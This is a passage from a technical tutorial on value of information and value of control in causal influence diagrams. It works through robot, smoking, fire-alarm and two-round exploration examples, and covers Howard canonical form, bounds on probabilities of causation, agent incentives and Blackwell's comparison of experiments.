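The robot has no reason to use the newspaper in the evening, so the newspaper isn't useful in the morning for predicting what the robot will do that evening. The score could still be useful because it is evidence of the wanted task, W.

Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that, in a soluble diagram, a link from a chance node survives this procedure if and only if some choice of numbers makes the observation valuable. To test a variable that the agent does not yet observe, the modeller first adds the link and checks that the diagram is still soluble.

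The single-decision proof does not carry over directly to several decisions. Suppose an agent sees a coin before an early choice and again before a late one, and earns 1 if its late choice matches the coin. The early look is worthless because the agent will see the coin again before the late choice. To make the early look valuable, the proof for several decisions adds a second task. Two random digits are hidden, and the agent's early choice determines which one it will see. In its late choice, the agent names a position and a digit. It earns 1 if the digit at that position is the one it named, and another 1 if the position matches the coin.

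An agent that sees the coin early can uncover the matching digit and earn 2. Without the early look, it uncovers the other digit half the time. In that case, it does best to name the matching position and guess the digit, which earns 1.5 on average. Its average earnings without the early look are therefore 1.75, so the early look is worth 0.25. The general proof links tasks like this one together so that each later decision gives the agent a reason to pass on what it learned earlier.

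The paper applies the criterion to a robot that receives orders from a person and is uncertain about the reward. Every order has a link that remains in the diagram, so orders can carry useful information about reward. The same holds for the person's actions in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams, implements the criterion. It uses the arrows of a soluble diagram to compute whether observing a chance variable could be valuable for a particular decision. Before van Merwijk and colleagues added the criterion, the library's test covered only diagrams with one decision.

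### Why remembered decisions need separate treatment

The completeness result covers links from chance nodes but not links from earlier decisions, such as the link from A1 to A2 that lets the robot remember its morning task. That link remains after the removal because the robot needs to know which task earned the score. But the robot can plan the whole day in advance, for example by deciding to cook in the morning, then cook again after a 10 and wash after a 0. It then doesn't need to remember what it did, so the memory has no value whatever the numbers are, even though the link passes the test.

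The trick works because the robot chooses its morning task without observing anything that matters. It would fail if the robot learned which task was wanted at breakfast and forgot by the evening, because it would need its morning task to remind it which one.

In that case the diagram is not soluble, because the meaning of the morning task depends on the rule the robot used to choose it. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study such diagrams in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. In their smallest example, which has the same structure, an agent sees a coin, makes a choice, and later has to match the coin while remembering only the choice. It succeeds every time if it remembers the choice and half the time if it doesn't.

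The most powerful existing test for insoluble diagrams comes from Lee and Bareinboim (2020). It uses the fact that, under a deterministic policy, knowing everything the agent observed before an action is enough to know the action. For example, a morning task chosen without observing anything is known from the start, so remembering it adds nothing, but one chosen after learning W is not known unless W is. The test can prove that some observations are worthless, but it is an open question whether it finds every observation that the arrows allow us to rule out.

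Carey and colleagues show that one of the conditions Lee and Bareinboim use to prove an observation worthless is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. In this class, every decision can affect the outcome, and every observation is d-connected to the outcome given the decision and its other observations. The outcome must also remain connected to the rule for the decision given all other observations and decisions, along with any actions they determine. If these requirements hold for every observation in the diagram, each observation, including memories of past decisions, is valuable for some choice of numbers.

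The remaining conditions are harder because an agent with several decisions may have other ways to pass information to itself. In one diagram, Carey and colleagues want to show that an agent could benefit from observing a bit (a value of 0 or 1), but the agent might work out the bit from its other observations. They prevent this by adding noise to one of those observations and limiting the information another can carry. The agent's expected payoff is then 10.99 if it observes the bit and at most 10.95 if it does not.

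The approach fails when Carey and colleagues add two more decisions to the diagram. The agent can choose the two new actions so that they differ exactly when the bit is 1, and later recover the bit by comparing them. It therefore expects 11 whether or not it observes the bit directly. Observing the bit might still be valuable in a problem with the same arrows but different numbers. Carey and colleagues could not find a construction that avoids this failure in general.

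Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes this work and describes it as a step toward a complete criterion. For an agent that forgets something important, a modeller can still discard any observation that Lee and Bareinboim's test proves worthless. Some of the remaining observations may be worthless too. To value one of them, the modeller has to assign probabilities and payoffs and solve the problem with and without its link.

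## Valuing information about a reward that the decision affects

The graphical tests for value of information exclude every descendant of the decision, including the reward that the decision produces. Yet a robot choosing between cooking and washing would gain from knowing how each task would turn out. To value that knowledge, a modeller must replace the reward with a variable that the robot's choice does not affect.

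### Why the reward cannot inform the decision that produces it

An arrow already runs from the robot's task to its reward, so an information link from the reward back to the task would create a cycle, and the robot's policy might no longer determine what happens. Suppose the owner wants cooking, and the robot's rule is to wash if its reward is 10 and cook if its reward is 0. Cooking gives a reward of 10, which requires washing, and washing gives a reward of 0, which requires cooking, so neither task is consistent with the rule. Under the opposite rule, to cook if the reward is 10 and wash if it is 0, both tasks are consistent, and the rule doesn't determine which one the robot does. Neither rule has an expected utility, so we can't calculate the value of observing the reward by subtracting the expected utility without the observation.

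Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, give a reason that doesn't depend on how we draw the problem. They define the fixed set of a decision as the uncertain variables that take the same values whatever the decision maker chooses. If a woman is deciding whether to smoke, her genotype is in the fixed set, but whether she gets lung cancer is not. Before she decides, she can in principle observe anything in the fixed set but nothing outside it, because what is outside still depends partly on her choice. Even an imaginary clairvoyant could tell her only what will happen if she smokes and what will happen if she doesn't.

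A year later, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter restated the idea using the statistician Leonard Savage's "state of the world", which together with the chosen act determines every consequence. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in each state of the world, it has the same value for every act. They point out that we must specify when we measure a variable. A cook can count the eggs in an omelette before deciding whether to add another, but cannot yet count the eggs that will be in it afterwards. Similarly, the score on the robot's screen now and the score after its next task are two variables, and only the first can inform its choice of task.

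A decision can affect a reward without changing the reward's probability. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, a person bets on a fair coin and wins with probability 0.5 whether she picks heads or tails. An ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin therefore needs no arrow from her bet to winning. We could then add an information link from winning to her bet without creating a cycle, and the calculated value of that link would be 0. But if she knew how the coin would land, she would always win. The value of 0 is misleading because the diagram omits the bet's effect on winning, even though its probabilities are right. A causal influence diagram must include an arrow from the bet to winning, so adding the information link would create a cycle.

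### What "no value of information" means for a future reward

Everitt and colleagues write in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the reward from a single action has no value of information because the agent could not know the reward before choosing its action. This reason leaves open whether the agent would want to know its reward in advance.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that do not descend from the decision. The future reward does descend from it, so the value of observing that reward is undefined, not zero. An observation has zero value when the agent's best expected reward is the same with and without it, as when a robot that already knows which task its owner wants also learns when the owner last ate.

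We can still value information about the reward each task would give. If the robot learned that cooking would give 10 and washing 0, it would know that the owner wants cooking. Learning the rewards is worth 4 when she wants cooking with probability 0.6, the same as learning her wish directly. An agent that placed no value on this information would give up 4 of a possible 10.

### Mapping variables and Howard canonical form

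A mapping variable records the value an outcome would take under each available action. The robot's choice determines which of the recorded rewards it receives, but does not change the mapping variable. We can therefore draw an information link from that variable to the decision without creating a cycle.

Heckerman and Shachter's main example is the decision whether to smoke. The mapping variable for lung cancer has four states:

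| State | If she doesn't smoke | If she smokes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cancer | Cancer |
| 2 | Cancer | No cancer |
| 3 | No cancer | No cancer |
| 4 | Cancer | Cancer |

Once we know the state and whether she smokes, we know whether she gets cancer. A causal influence diagram is in Howard canonical form when every descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents in this way. Ronald Howard developed the form to make value of information easier to compute. Heckerman and Shachter show how to convert any influence diagram into it:

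1. Look for arrows from variables that the decision affects to variables that it does not. An arrow from lung cancer to genotype might express that a diagnosis is evidence about a person's genes. If there are any such arrows, rebuild the diagram by placing the unaffected variables first and reassessing the probabilities.
2. Add any arrows that the diagram needs to be causal, such as the arrow from the bet to winning.
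3. Give each chance variable that the decision affects its own mapping variable. For lung cancer, this is the variable in the table. Make lung cancer a deterministic function of smoking and the mapping variable. If genotype had an arrow to lung cancer, redirect it to the mapping variable.
4. Assess any remaining dependence among the variables that the decision does not affect. If the same genes influence lung cancer and heart disease but the diagram leaves them out, the mapping variables for the two diseases are dependent, and the diagram has to show that.

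The conversion moves the uncertainty about lung cancer into a variable that smoking does not affect. The robot's original diagram was already in this form, because the task the robot does and the task the owner wants together determine the reward. The node for the task the owner wants served as the mapping variable. If the robot could burn the dinner by accident, the diagram would need to be converted.

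Everitt and colleagues call Howard canonical form the closest alternative to their own model. It supports counterfactual reasoning only about variables downstream of a decision, but response incentives also require such reasoning about upstream variables, so they don't use it.

A mapping variable can also describe how one chance variable depends on another, but the model may need an additional action. In an example from the 1995 paper, a doctor recommends for or against a drug, and some patients take it whatever the doctor says. If one of them recovers, we can't tell from the effect of either recommendation whether he would have recovered without the drug. Heckerman and Shachter therefore require the model to include an action that directly sets whether he takes the drug, so that the mapping from taking it to recovery is well defined. A mapping from the robot's reward to its score would likewise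 need an action that could set the reward, even if nobody can carry it out in practice.

### What the conversion costs

The ordinary smoking diagram needs two probabilities for lung cancer, one with smoking and one without. The mapping variable needs three, because it has four states whose probabilities sum to 1. (The 1994 paper counts only one for the ordinary diagram, but the 1995 paper gives two for a relationship with the same structure.)

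The first two probabilities don't determine the third. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of lung cancer if she smokes and a 5% chance if she doesn't. State 4, in which she gets cancer either way, could have any probability from 0 to 0.05. If it is 0.05, nobody like her avoids cancer by smoking. If it is 0, smoking would prevent cancer in the 5% of people like her who would get it if they didn't smoke. Both values are consistent with the original diagram.

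If an outcome has r possible values and its parents have q possible settings, the mapping variable needs up to r^q states, because each setting can lead to any of the r values. A reward with 11 levels needs 121 states for two actions and 161,051 for five. Only parents that the decision affects count towards q, which is one reason to keep genotype outside the mapping. Including genotype, which has two values, would increase the number of states for lung cancer from four to sixteen.

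Heckerman and Shachter call the assessment formidable in general, but note that reasonable independence assumptions often reduce the work. Ten actions that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible joint outcomes. If the outcomes are independent, the modeller needs to assess only ten probabilities.

### Three problems with the same diagram

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions, a and b. Each gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives 0. The agent expects 0.5 without further information, and the ordinary diagram contains nothing else that matters. The value of knowing both outcomes in advance depends on how they go together:

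| Relationship between the outcomes | Both succeed | Only a succeeds | Only b succeeds | Neither succeeds | Expected reward if known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An informed agent earns 1 whenever at least one action would succeed. If the actions always succeed or fail together, the agent learns how much it will earn but cannot change it. If exactly one action would succeed, the agent can always choose that one.

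Suppose we test the actions on many similar cases, choosing one action at random for each. We'll find that a and b each succeed half the time, whichever row of the table is true. With more data of the same kind, we could estimate the two success rates more precisely, but we still wouldn't know which row is true.

The rows also differ in what they imply about the action not taken. If the agent takes a and succeeds, the probability that b would also have succeeded is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the row. Heckerman and Shachter compute such counterfactual probabilities by copying the decision and everything it affects. The original represents what happened, the copy represents the alternative, and both share the same mapping variable.

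An agent choosing without further information doesn't need to know how the outcomes of its possible choices are related. Heckerman and Shachter accept that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making the decision. The modeller needs the joint probabilities of those outcomes to value information about the reward, or to reason about what another choice would have produced.

### Bounds from the success probabilities

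Let a succeed with probability p and b with probability q, where a is at least as likely to succeed, so p ≥ q. Without information, the agent takes a and expects p. With full information, it earns 1 unless both actions would fail. The information therefore helps only when a would fail and b would succeed:

value = P(a or b succeeds) − p = P(a fails and b succeeds)

This probability cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed the probability that b succeeds or the probability that a fails. The bounds are therefore

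0 ≤ value ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

The value is 0 if a succeeds whenever b does. It reaches the upper bound if a and b succeed together as rarely as possible. If the outcomes are independent, the value is q(1 − p).

Tian and Pearl (2000) derive the same limits in *Probabilities of Causation*, which studies how to judge whether one event caused another. They bound the probability that an outcome would occur with a treatment and would not occur without it. If b is the treatment and a is its absence, this is the probability that b succeeds and a fails. They show that the bounds are sharp, meaning no one can tighten them without further data or assumptions.

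The cooking robot example reaches the upper bound. Its two tasks have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and exactly one would succeed, so knowing the outcomes raises the robot's chance of success by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. Success gives a reward of 10, so the information is worth 4. If the outcomes were independent, with the same probabilities, the information would be worth 1.6.

Sometimes the bounds are all a modeller needs. If a succeeds 99% of the time, knowing both outcomes is worth at most 0.01, so there is little reason to worry about how the outcomes are correlated. With more actions, the range of possible values can be much wider. By the same argument, the value for any number of actions is at least 0 and at most the sum of their success probabilities, capped at 1, minus the highest success probability. If ten actions each succeed 10% of the time, the value could be anywhere from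 0 to 0.9. It is about 0.55 if they are independent.

### Knowing a reward and controlling it

An agent may have much to gain from controlling its reward even when it gains nothing from knowing it. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, distinguish three measures:

- The value of do is the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to set a variable to its best value.
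- The value of control is the most she should pay the wizard to choose how the variable responds to its causes, which means choosing the state of its mapping variable.
- The value of revelation is how much better off she would be if she observed that the variable had taken its best value without any intervention.

In the two-action example, a wizard could guarantee the agent a reward of 1. The value of do and the value of control for the reward are therefore both 0.5 in all three rows, while the value of information ranges from 0 to 0.5.

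The value of revelation is defined only for variables that the agent's decisions do not affect. It therefore can't apply to the reward before the agent acts, but we can calculate it for the mapping variable. In every row, some state of the mapping variable lets the agent earn 1, and learning that this state holds raises its expected reward by 0.5. The value of information averages over all the states the agent might learn about, including unfavorable ones. When the outcomes always agree, the agent is equally likely to learn that it will earn 1 or that it will earn 0, so its expected reward stays at 0.5 on average.

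Learning that a variable has a good value can also have different implications from setting it to that value. Shachter and Heckerman point out that a person is better off if she can choose to pay no income tax, but if she learns that she will pay none, she has probably lost her job.

The wizard's intervention must also affect only what the decision maker intends. In one horror story, a man wishes for wealth on a monkey's paw and receives it through the death of his son. The value of being wealthy with everything else unchanged would badly overstate the value of that wish.

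### Can we justify the extra assumptions?

Nobody can observe both outcomes of a one-off choice. A person who gives up smoking, for example, will not find out for certain what would have happened had she continued. Heckerman and Shachter still consider a mapping variable clearly defined, because a clairvoyant could always say which state it is in. They treat its probabilities as the decision maker's own beliefs. In their experience, people are comfortable judging whether a variable would stay the same under a different choice. Assigning probabilities to all the states is harder, and they acknowledge that counterfactual variables can confuse people.

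Tian and Pearl discuss monotonicity, the assumption that switching to one of the actions, say from b to a, never turns a success into a failure. In epidemiology, this is the assumption that exposure to a risk factor never prevents a disease. Under monotonicity, knowing both outcomes is worth exactly 0, so a modeller who assumes it for convenience also assumes that the information is worthless.

Assuming that the two actions' outcomes are independent also requires a reason. If both actions depend on the same machine, they may tend to fail together. If they depend on opposite answers to one question, as cooking and washing do, one succeeds when the other fails. The structural models in *Agent Incentives* don't justify the assumption, even though they give each variable its own independent source of randomness. The reward is one variable, so a single source determines it under both actions,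 and any row of the table is compatible with those models.

Data on people's own choices can narrow the bounds. Suppose randomised tests show that each action succeeds half the time, but an experienced person choosing freely in similar cases succeeds 80% of the time. Then at least one of the actions would succeed in at least 80% of cases, so knowing both outcomes is worth at least 0.3. The upper bound is still 0.5. Monotonicity also cannot hold here, because under it free choice could not beat always taking the better action.

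Such data can also lower the upper bound. Suppose people choose a in half the cases and always succeed, and choose b in the other half and always fail. In randomised tests, each action still has a success rate of 0.5. Then a must fail in every case where people chose b, and b must succeed in every case where they chose a. Both actions therefore have the same outcome in every case, so knowing the outcomes in advance is worth nothing.

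Tian and Pearl give general formulas for combining the two kinds of data. A later paper on the role of observational data, *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), studies how much the bounds improve on average. The combination is valid only if both datasets come from the same population. If the expert worked on easier cases, for example, the information would look more valuable than it is.

Knowing more about what causes success can also narrow the range of possible values for full knowledge of the outcomes. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete causal knowledge to exclude some of the possible joint distributions. Suppose, for example, that half of all days are sunny. Action a succeeds on 90% of sunny days and 10% of rainy days, and b does the reverse. Both actions still succeed half the time, but an agent that knows the weather can succeed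 90% of the time. Full knowledge of the outcomes must therefore be worth between 0.4 and 0.5.

Data can refute some assumptions but never conclusively confirm them. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) considers outcomes with several ordered levels and an assumption that determines their whole joint distribution under two actions. Data can contradict this assumption by showing that it implies impossible joint probabilities. Even if they don't, other joint distributions may fit the data equally well. Unless a modeller has a better reason to choose one of them, reporting the range of values is more honest than reporting a single number.

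### Tests that reveal part of the mapping

A test can give partial information about a mapping variable. Heckerman and Shachter imagine a laboratory test of how susceptible a person's lung tissue is to cancer in the presence of tobacco smoke. She could take the test before deciding whether to smoke, and its result would change the probabilities of the four states. She should pay no more for this test, or any other, than the value of knowing the state exactly.

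In the two-action example, the agent can get the full value by learning only one action's outcome. It takes a if it learns that a would succeed and b otherwise, so it fails only if both actions would fail. Learning only b's outcome works equally well. This shortcut depends on having only two actions and two possible rewards.

Suppose instead that the test of a is right 80% of the time, whether a would succeed or fail, and gives no other information about b:

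| Relationship between the outcomes | Exact test of a | Test that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 0 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0.5 | 0.3 |

To determine a test's value, we therefore need to know what we can infer about b from the result for a, in addition to the test's accuracy and how often each action succeeds.

For some rewards, no practical test exists. If a machine draws a random number after the agent acts, a clairvoyant could report the result of each action in advance, but the agent may have no way to learn anything about those results beforehand. The value of knowing the mapping variable is then still a valid upper limit, though the agent cannot obtain any of it. If a simulator can restart from the same saved state with the same random numbers, the modeller can run both actions and observe both outcomes, at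 least for the simulated problem.

An agent can also learn about the mapping from its own past choices if the mapping stays the same. Heckerman and Shachter consider someone who has not smoked for a year, has not developed lung cancer, and wants to know her risk if she starts. If the same mapping applies next year, she can exclude states 2 and 4, in which she would have developed cancer without smoking. Her new risk depends on the probability of state 4 before she excluded it, which the original diagram left out. With the 20% and 5% risks from before, her chance of cancer if she smokes is now about 16% if that probability had been 0.05, or about 21% if it had been 0.

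## Valuing a reward observation that an earlier action produces

A reward comes too late to inform the choice that produces it, but it can inform the next one. We can value that information link by subtraction, as usual, but this is difficult because the first action affects both how much reward the agent gets and how much it learns. The agent may benefit from accepting a lower reward at first to learn something useful for later. Researchers call this exploration.

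### Two rounds with an unknown option

An agent chooses twice between two options. The safe option always pays 0.5. The unknown option pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It is either good, with a 0.9 probability of success each time, or poor, with a 0.1 probability, and its quality is the same in both rounds. The agent initially believes the unknown option is good with probability 0.4. It must choose the unknown option to learn whether that option succeeds.

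This diagram is the same as the one for the household robot's two-task day, but without the score. A1 and A2 are now the two choices, and R1 and R2 are their rewards. The option's quality, Q, replaces the wanted task, so Q has an arrow to each reward. The agent observes R1 directly before choosing A2. Everitt and colleagues described this way of modelling unknown rewards in 2019.

The unknown option succeeds in any one round with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. An agent that cannot see its first reward therefore does best by choosing the safe option twice, for a total reward of 1.

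Suppose instead that the agent takes the unknown option first and sees the result:

- With probability 0.42 it succeeds. The probability that the option is good rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and the chance of a second success rises to about 0.79. The agent should choose the unknown option again.
- With probability 0.58 it fails. The probability that the option is good falls to 0.04/0.58, or about 0.07, and the chance of success next time falls to about 0.16. The agent should switch to the safe option.

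The probability of two successes in a row is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. The agent therefore expects 0.33 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.62 in the second round. With the 0.42 from the first round, its expected total is 1.04.

### Three values for the same link

The value of seeing the first reward depends on what we assume about the first choice:

| First choice | Expected total without seeing R1 | Expected total seeing R1 | Value of seeing R1 |
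|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fixed on unknown | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Optimised again | 1.00 (safe) | 1.04 (unknown) | 0.04 |

The first row gives the observation's value to an agent that will play the safe option first regardless. The agent sees the reward of 0.5 it already expected and learns nothing about the unknown option.

The observation is worth 0.12 to an agent that will take the unknown option first regardless, and also to an agent that has just taken it and can decide whether to look at the result.

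The 0.04 is what an agent gains from being able to see its first reward if it knows this in advance and can plan both rounds accordingly. This is the value of information as we have defined it, because the best expected utility of a diagram is a maximum over whole policies. Being able to see the reward changes the best first choice from safe to unknown, which lowers expected reward by 0.08 in the first round and raises it by 0.12 in the second.

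A modeller can easily calculate the wrong value. If she solves the problem without the link, then adds the link but keeps the first decision from that solution, she will get 0 and conclude that the observation is useless. If she studies an agent that is already exploring, she will get 0.12, which doesn't account for the reward the agent gives up by exploring.

These two mistakes still give bounds on the value of information. Fixing the first choice at the option that is best without the link gives a lower bound, because an agent with the link might do better with a different first choice. Fixing it at the option that is best with the link gives an upper bound, because an agent without the link might do better with a different first choice. Here the bounds are 0 and 0.12.

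The graphical test can't distinguish the three cases. The link from R1 to A2 passes the test because R1 is evidence about Q, and Q affects R2. If the agent plays safe, R1 is always 0.5 and gives no evidence about Q, but the diagram still includes the arrow from Q to R1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that influence diagrams are not ideal when an earlier outcome determines part of the structure. A decision tree could show the dependence on Q in one branch and omit it in the other, but it would be larger.

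### When exploring is worth it

Let p be the agent's initial probability that the unknown option is good. Taking the unknown option first, then repeating it after a success or switching to the safe option after a failure, has an expected total reward of 0.56 + 1.2p. Taking the safe option twice gives 1, so exploring is better only if p is above about 0.37.

At p = 0.35, seeing the result would be worth 0.10 to an agent that had taken the unknown option. But taking it would lower the agent's expected first-round reward by 0.12, so the agent takes the safe option and the link has no value. At p = 0.6, the agent would take the unknown option even if it couldn't see the result, so it gives up no expected first-round reward to explore, and the link is worth the full value of seeing the result, 0.12. The link's value peaks at 0.16 when p = 0.5, where the two options have the same expected first-round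 reward. It falls to 0 again at p = 0.9, because the agent would no longer switch even after a failure.

Exploring is also worth more when more rounds remain. With a third round, the agent can use what it learned twice. If it repeats the unknown option twice after a success and plays safe twice after a failure, its expected total reward is 0.42 + 0.66 + 0.58 = 1.66, compared with 1.5 from playing safe throughout. Seeing the first reward is therefore worth 0.16, even if the agent never sees the second reward.

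### Paying to see the reward

Suppose the agent has to pay a fee of 0.05 to see the result of its first choice. It has three plans worth considering:

| Plan | First reward | Second reward | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Unknown without looking, then safe | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Unknown, pay to look, then follow the result | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

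The agent should play safe twice and not buy the observation. The most it should plan to pay for the observation is 0.04. But if it had already taken the unknown option, perhaps by mistake, it should pay the fee, because the observation would raise its expected total from 0.92 to 0.99. The 0.08 is already lost by then, so it should not affect the decision.

To draw this problem, we add a decision about whether to look, with an arrow to the utility node for the fee. We also add a node for what the agent sees, with arrows from R1 and the decision to look. The link to A2 now comes from this node. *Sequential Decisions*, a chapter from the same textbook as the fire alarm problem, uses this construction for smoke. The agent sees smoke only if there is smoke and the agent checks for it. Checking lowers utility by 20, calling the fire department lowers it by 200, and failing to call when there is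 a fire lowers it by 5,000. Checking has no direct benefit, but the best policy is to check whenever there is a report of people leaving the building.

The textbook calls checking an information-seeking action and notes that it can be represented in the diagram like any other action. Most actions both affect the world and provide information. In the textbook's medical example, a doctor chooses a test and then a treatment. The test result depends on the disease and the chosen test, and the utility includes the cost of testing. The diagram has no arrow from the test to the patient's outcome, which means the test is assumed to have no side effects. If a test could harm the patient, the modeller would need to add that arrow, though testing might still be worthwhile.

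The value of a link is the difference in value between a problem with the link and the same problem without it. The net value of an information-gathering action is the difference in value between two actions in the same problem. Both are 0.04 in the two-round example without a fee, because an agent without the link would play safe. At p = 0.6, the link is worth 0.12, but taking the unknown option first is better than playing safe first by 0.20, because it also earns 0.08 more in the first round. The link can't have a negative value here, but gathering information can, since exploring and looking has a net value of −0.01 with the fee.

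### Influence for control and influence for information

The first choice affects R1, and the agent might want to affect R1 either for the reward itself or for what R1 will reveal. Everitt and colleagues separated these reasons in 2019. They say an agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if changing how that variable depends on its parents could raise the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. Their graphical test for a single decision first removes the information links that fail the test for value of information. The agent can have an intervention incentive on a variable if a directed path still runs from that variable to a utility node.

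The incentive is for control if a path to utility avoids the decision, and for better information if the path passes through the decision and includes an observation that would still be useful evidence after we deleted every arrow leaving that observation. The condition about deleted arrows excludes observations that matter only because of their own effects.

In their example, a system recommends calorie intake from a step count. Increasing the person's physical activity would improve fitness directly, so the incentive to increase it is for control. Updating the step counter's firmware would help only by making the count more accurate, so that the system could recommend a better intake. The incentive to update the firmware is therefore for better information.

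Wanting to influence a variable also differs from wanting to observe it. If the system already knows the firmware, learning about the person who designed the tracker adds nothing, but improving the designer's skill could have produced a better tracker. Dirty gym clothes, by contrast, could be useful evidence that someone has exercised, but making clothes dirty doesn't improve fitness.

In the two-round problem, R1 has both kinds of path, one directly to the utility and one through A2 and R2. The incentive to control R1 favours the safe option as the first choice, because it earns 0.08 more, but the incentive to gain information favours the unknown option, because it gains 0.12 later. The graph shows both incentives, but we need the numbers to tell which is stronger.

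An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable that it cannot influence. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, therefore defines an instrumental control incentive, which exists when the agent's decision can change its utility by changing the variable. The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. A system that recommends posts might benefit if users had started with different opinions, but it can't change those original opinions. It can change the opinions users hold after reading the posts, so only these later opinions pass the test.

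This later test covers both reasons for influence, because a path can reach utility directly or through what the agent observes. However, it allows only one decision, so to apply it to A1 we have to turn A2 into a chance node by fixing its policy in advance. That policy has to be one that would use the information. If the policy is to repeat a success and switch after a failure, taking the unknown option first is worth 1.04. If the policy is to play safe regardless of the result, the same first action is worth 0.92 and exploration looks like a mistake.

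### How control can destroy information

*The Value of Information and Control* measures the value of controlling a variable by turning its chance node into a decision node and solving the problem again. In the fire alarm problem, the agent's expected utility falls from −22.6 to −23.2 if it controls whether there is smoke but cannot observe fire. Smoke is normally evidence of fire because fire produces it, but the agent loses this evidence when it produces or prevents the smoke itself. Preventing smoke also brings no separate benefit, because smoke itself does no harm in this problem.

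If the agent observes whether there is a fire when it controls the smoke, and remembers this when it decides whether to call, its expected utility rises to −2. All of this gain comes from the information link that lets the agent observe the fire, so a modeller would be wrong to report it as the value of controlling the smoke.

The same thing happens in the umbrella problem. Harvey calculates in *Value of Information and Control* that if the agent chooses the forecast itself without seeing the weather, its expected utility falls from 77 to 70, the same as with no forecast.

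Control cannot be harmful in this way under the definition in *Agent Incentives*. There the agent chooses a new function for the variable. This function can use everything the old one did, including the variable's own source of randomness, so the agent can always keep the old function and lose nothing. The textbook gives a similar guarantee if the new decision node keeps all the parents of the chance node it replaces. In practice, agents often lack this option. For example, when cooking fogs the household robot's camera, the robot cannot cook and also keep the camera's old accuracy.

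### The same arrows for sharpening and jamming

Suppose the agent in the two-round problem no longer sees R1 directly. Instead, a screen shows a report of whether the unknown option succeeded, which is correct with probability q. After taking the unknown option, the agent expects a second-round reward of 0.62 if it follows a correct report and 0.30 if it follows a wrong one. The reward is lower after a wrong report because the agent tends to repeat failures and abandon successes. Following the screen is therefore worth 0.30 + 0.32q, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it and choosing the safe option.

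| How often the screen is right | Value if the first choice is fixed on unknown | Value if the first choice is optimised again |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.056 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

With a screen that is right 80% of the time, the agent would still use the report if it had taken the unknown option, but the report is no longer accurate enough to justify taking that option.

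Before the first round, the agent now has a free action that affects only the screen. In one version, the screen is dirty and right 60% of the time, and the agent can clean it so that it is always right. In the other, the screen is clean and always right, and the agent can smear it, which reduces its accuracy to 60%. Both versions have the same diagram, with an arrow from the new action to the screen's report and a link from the report to A2. A path therefore runs from the action through the report to the agent's utility, so in both versions the graph allows an incentive to influence the report for information.

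Cleaning the screen raises the agent's best expected total from 1 to 1.04, while smearing it lowers the total from 1.04 to 1. The agent should therefore clean the screen in the first version and avoid smearing it in the second. As with the arrow from the household robot's task to its score, we can tell whether the action makes feedback more or less informative only from the probabilities behind the arrow.

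### Comparing feedback without knowing the payoffs

The difference between a clean screen and a smeared one does not depend on what the agent wants. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) explains how to make such comparisons in general. For Blackwell, an experiment is anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state. In our example, the state is whether the unknown option is good or poor, and each version of the screen is an experiment.

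One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who observes the first can achieve anything she could achieve by observing the second. Blackwell credits this idea to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and it allows the two to be equally informative. Checking every decision problem would be impossible, so we check an easier condition, whether someone who sees only the first observation could imitate the second by adding randomness. The imitation must have the same probabilities as the second observation in every state, and the person must produce it without knowing the state.

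Anyone who sees a perfect screen can imitate one that is right 80% of the time by reversing the report 20% of the time. They could then follow any plan meant for the less accurate screen and do equally well. The perfect screen is therefore at least as useful, whatever rewards the options give.

Blackwell proved in 1951 that if one experiment can imitate another, it is always more informative. He also proved the converse for two states, as we have here, but left it open for larger numbers of states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extends it to experiments with infinitely many.

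Another way to compare experiments is by how far they move beliefs. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, explains that a more informative experiment spreads beliefs further from their starting point while leaving their average the same. After the unknown option's first round, a perfect screen changes the agent's probability that the option is good from 0.4 to 0.86 or 0.07. A screen that is right 80% of the time changes it only to about 0.65 or 0.19.

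QuantEcon also checks imitation numerically. One of its experiments has three signals, and a second merges them into two by assigning the middle signal at random. A computer search finds a way to produce the second experiment's signals from the first's, but no way to produce the first's from the second's.

Many pairs of experiments have no ranking. Suppose that, before a single choice, the agent can use one of two tests. The lenient test passes every good option and half of the poor ones. The strict test passes half of the good options and none of the poor ones. Neither can imitate the other, and which is more valuable depends on the safe payment:

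| Safe payment | Value of the lenient test | Value of the strict test |
|---|---|---|
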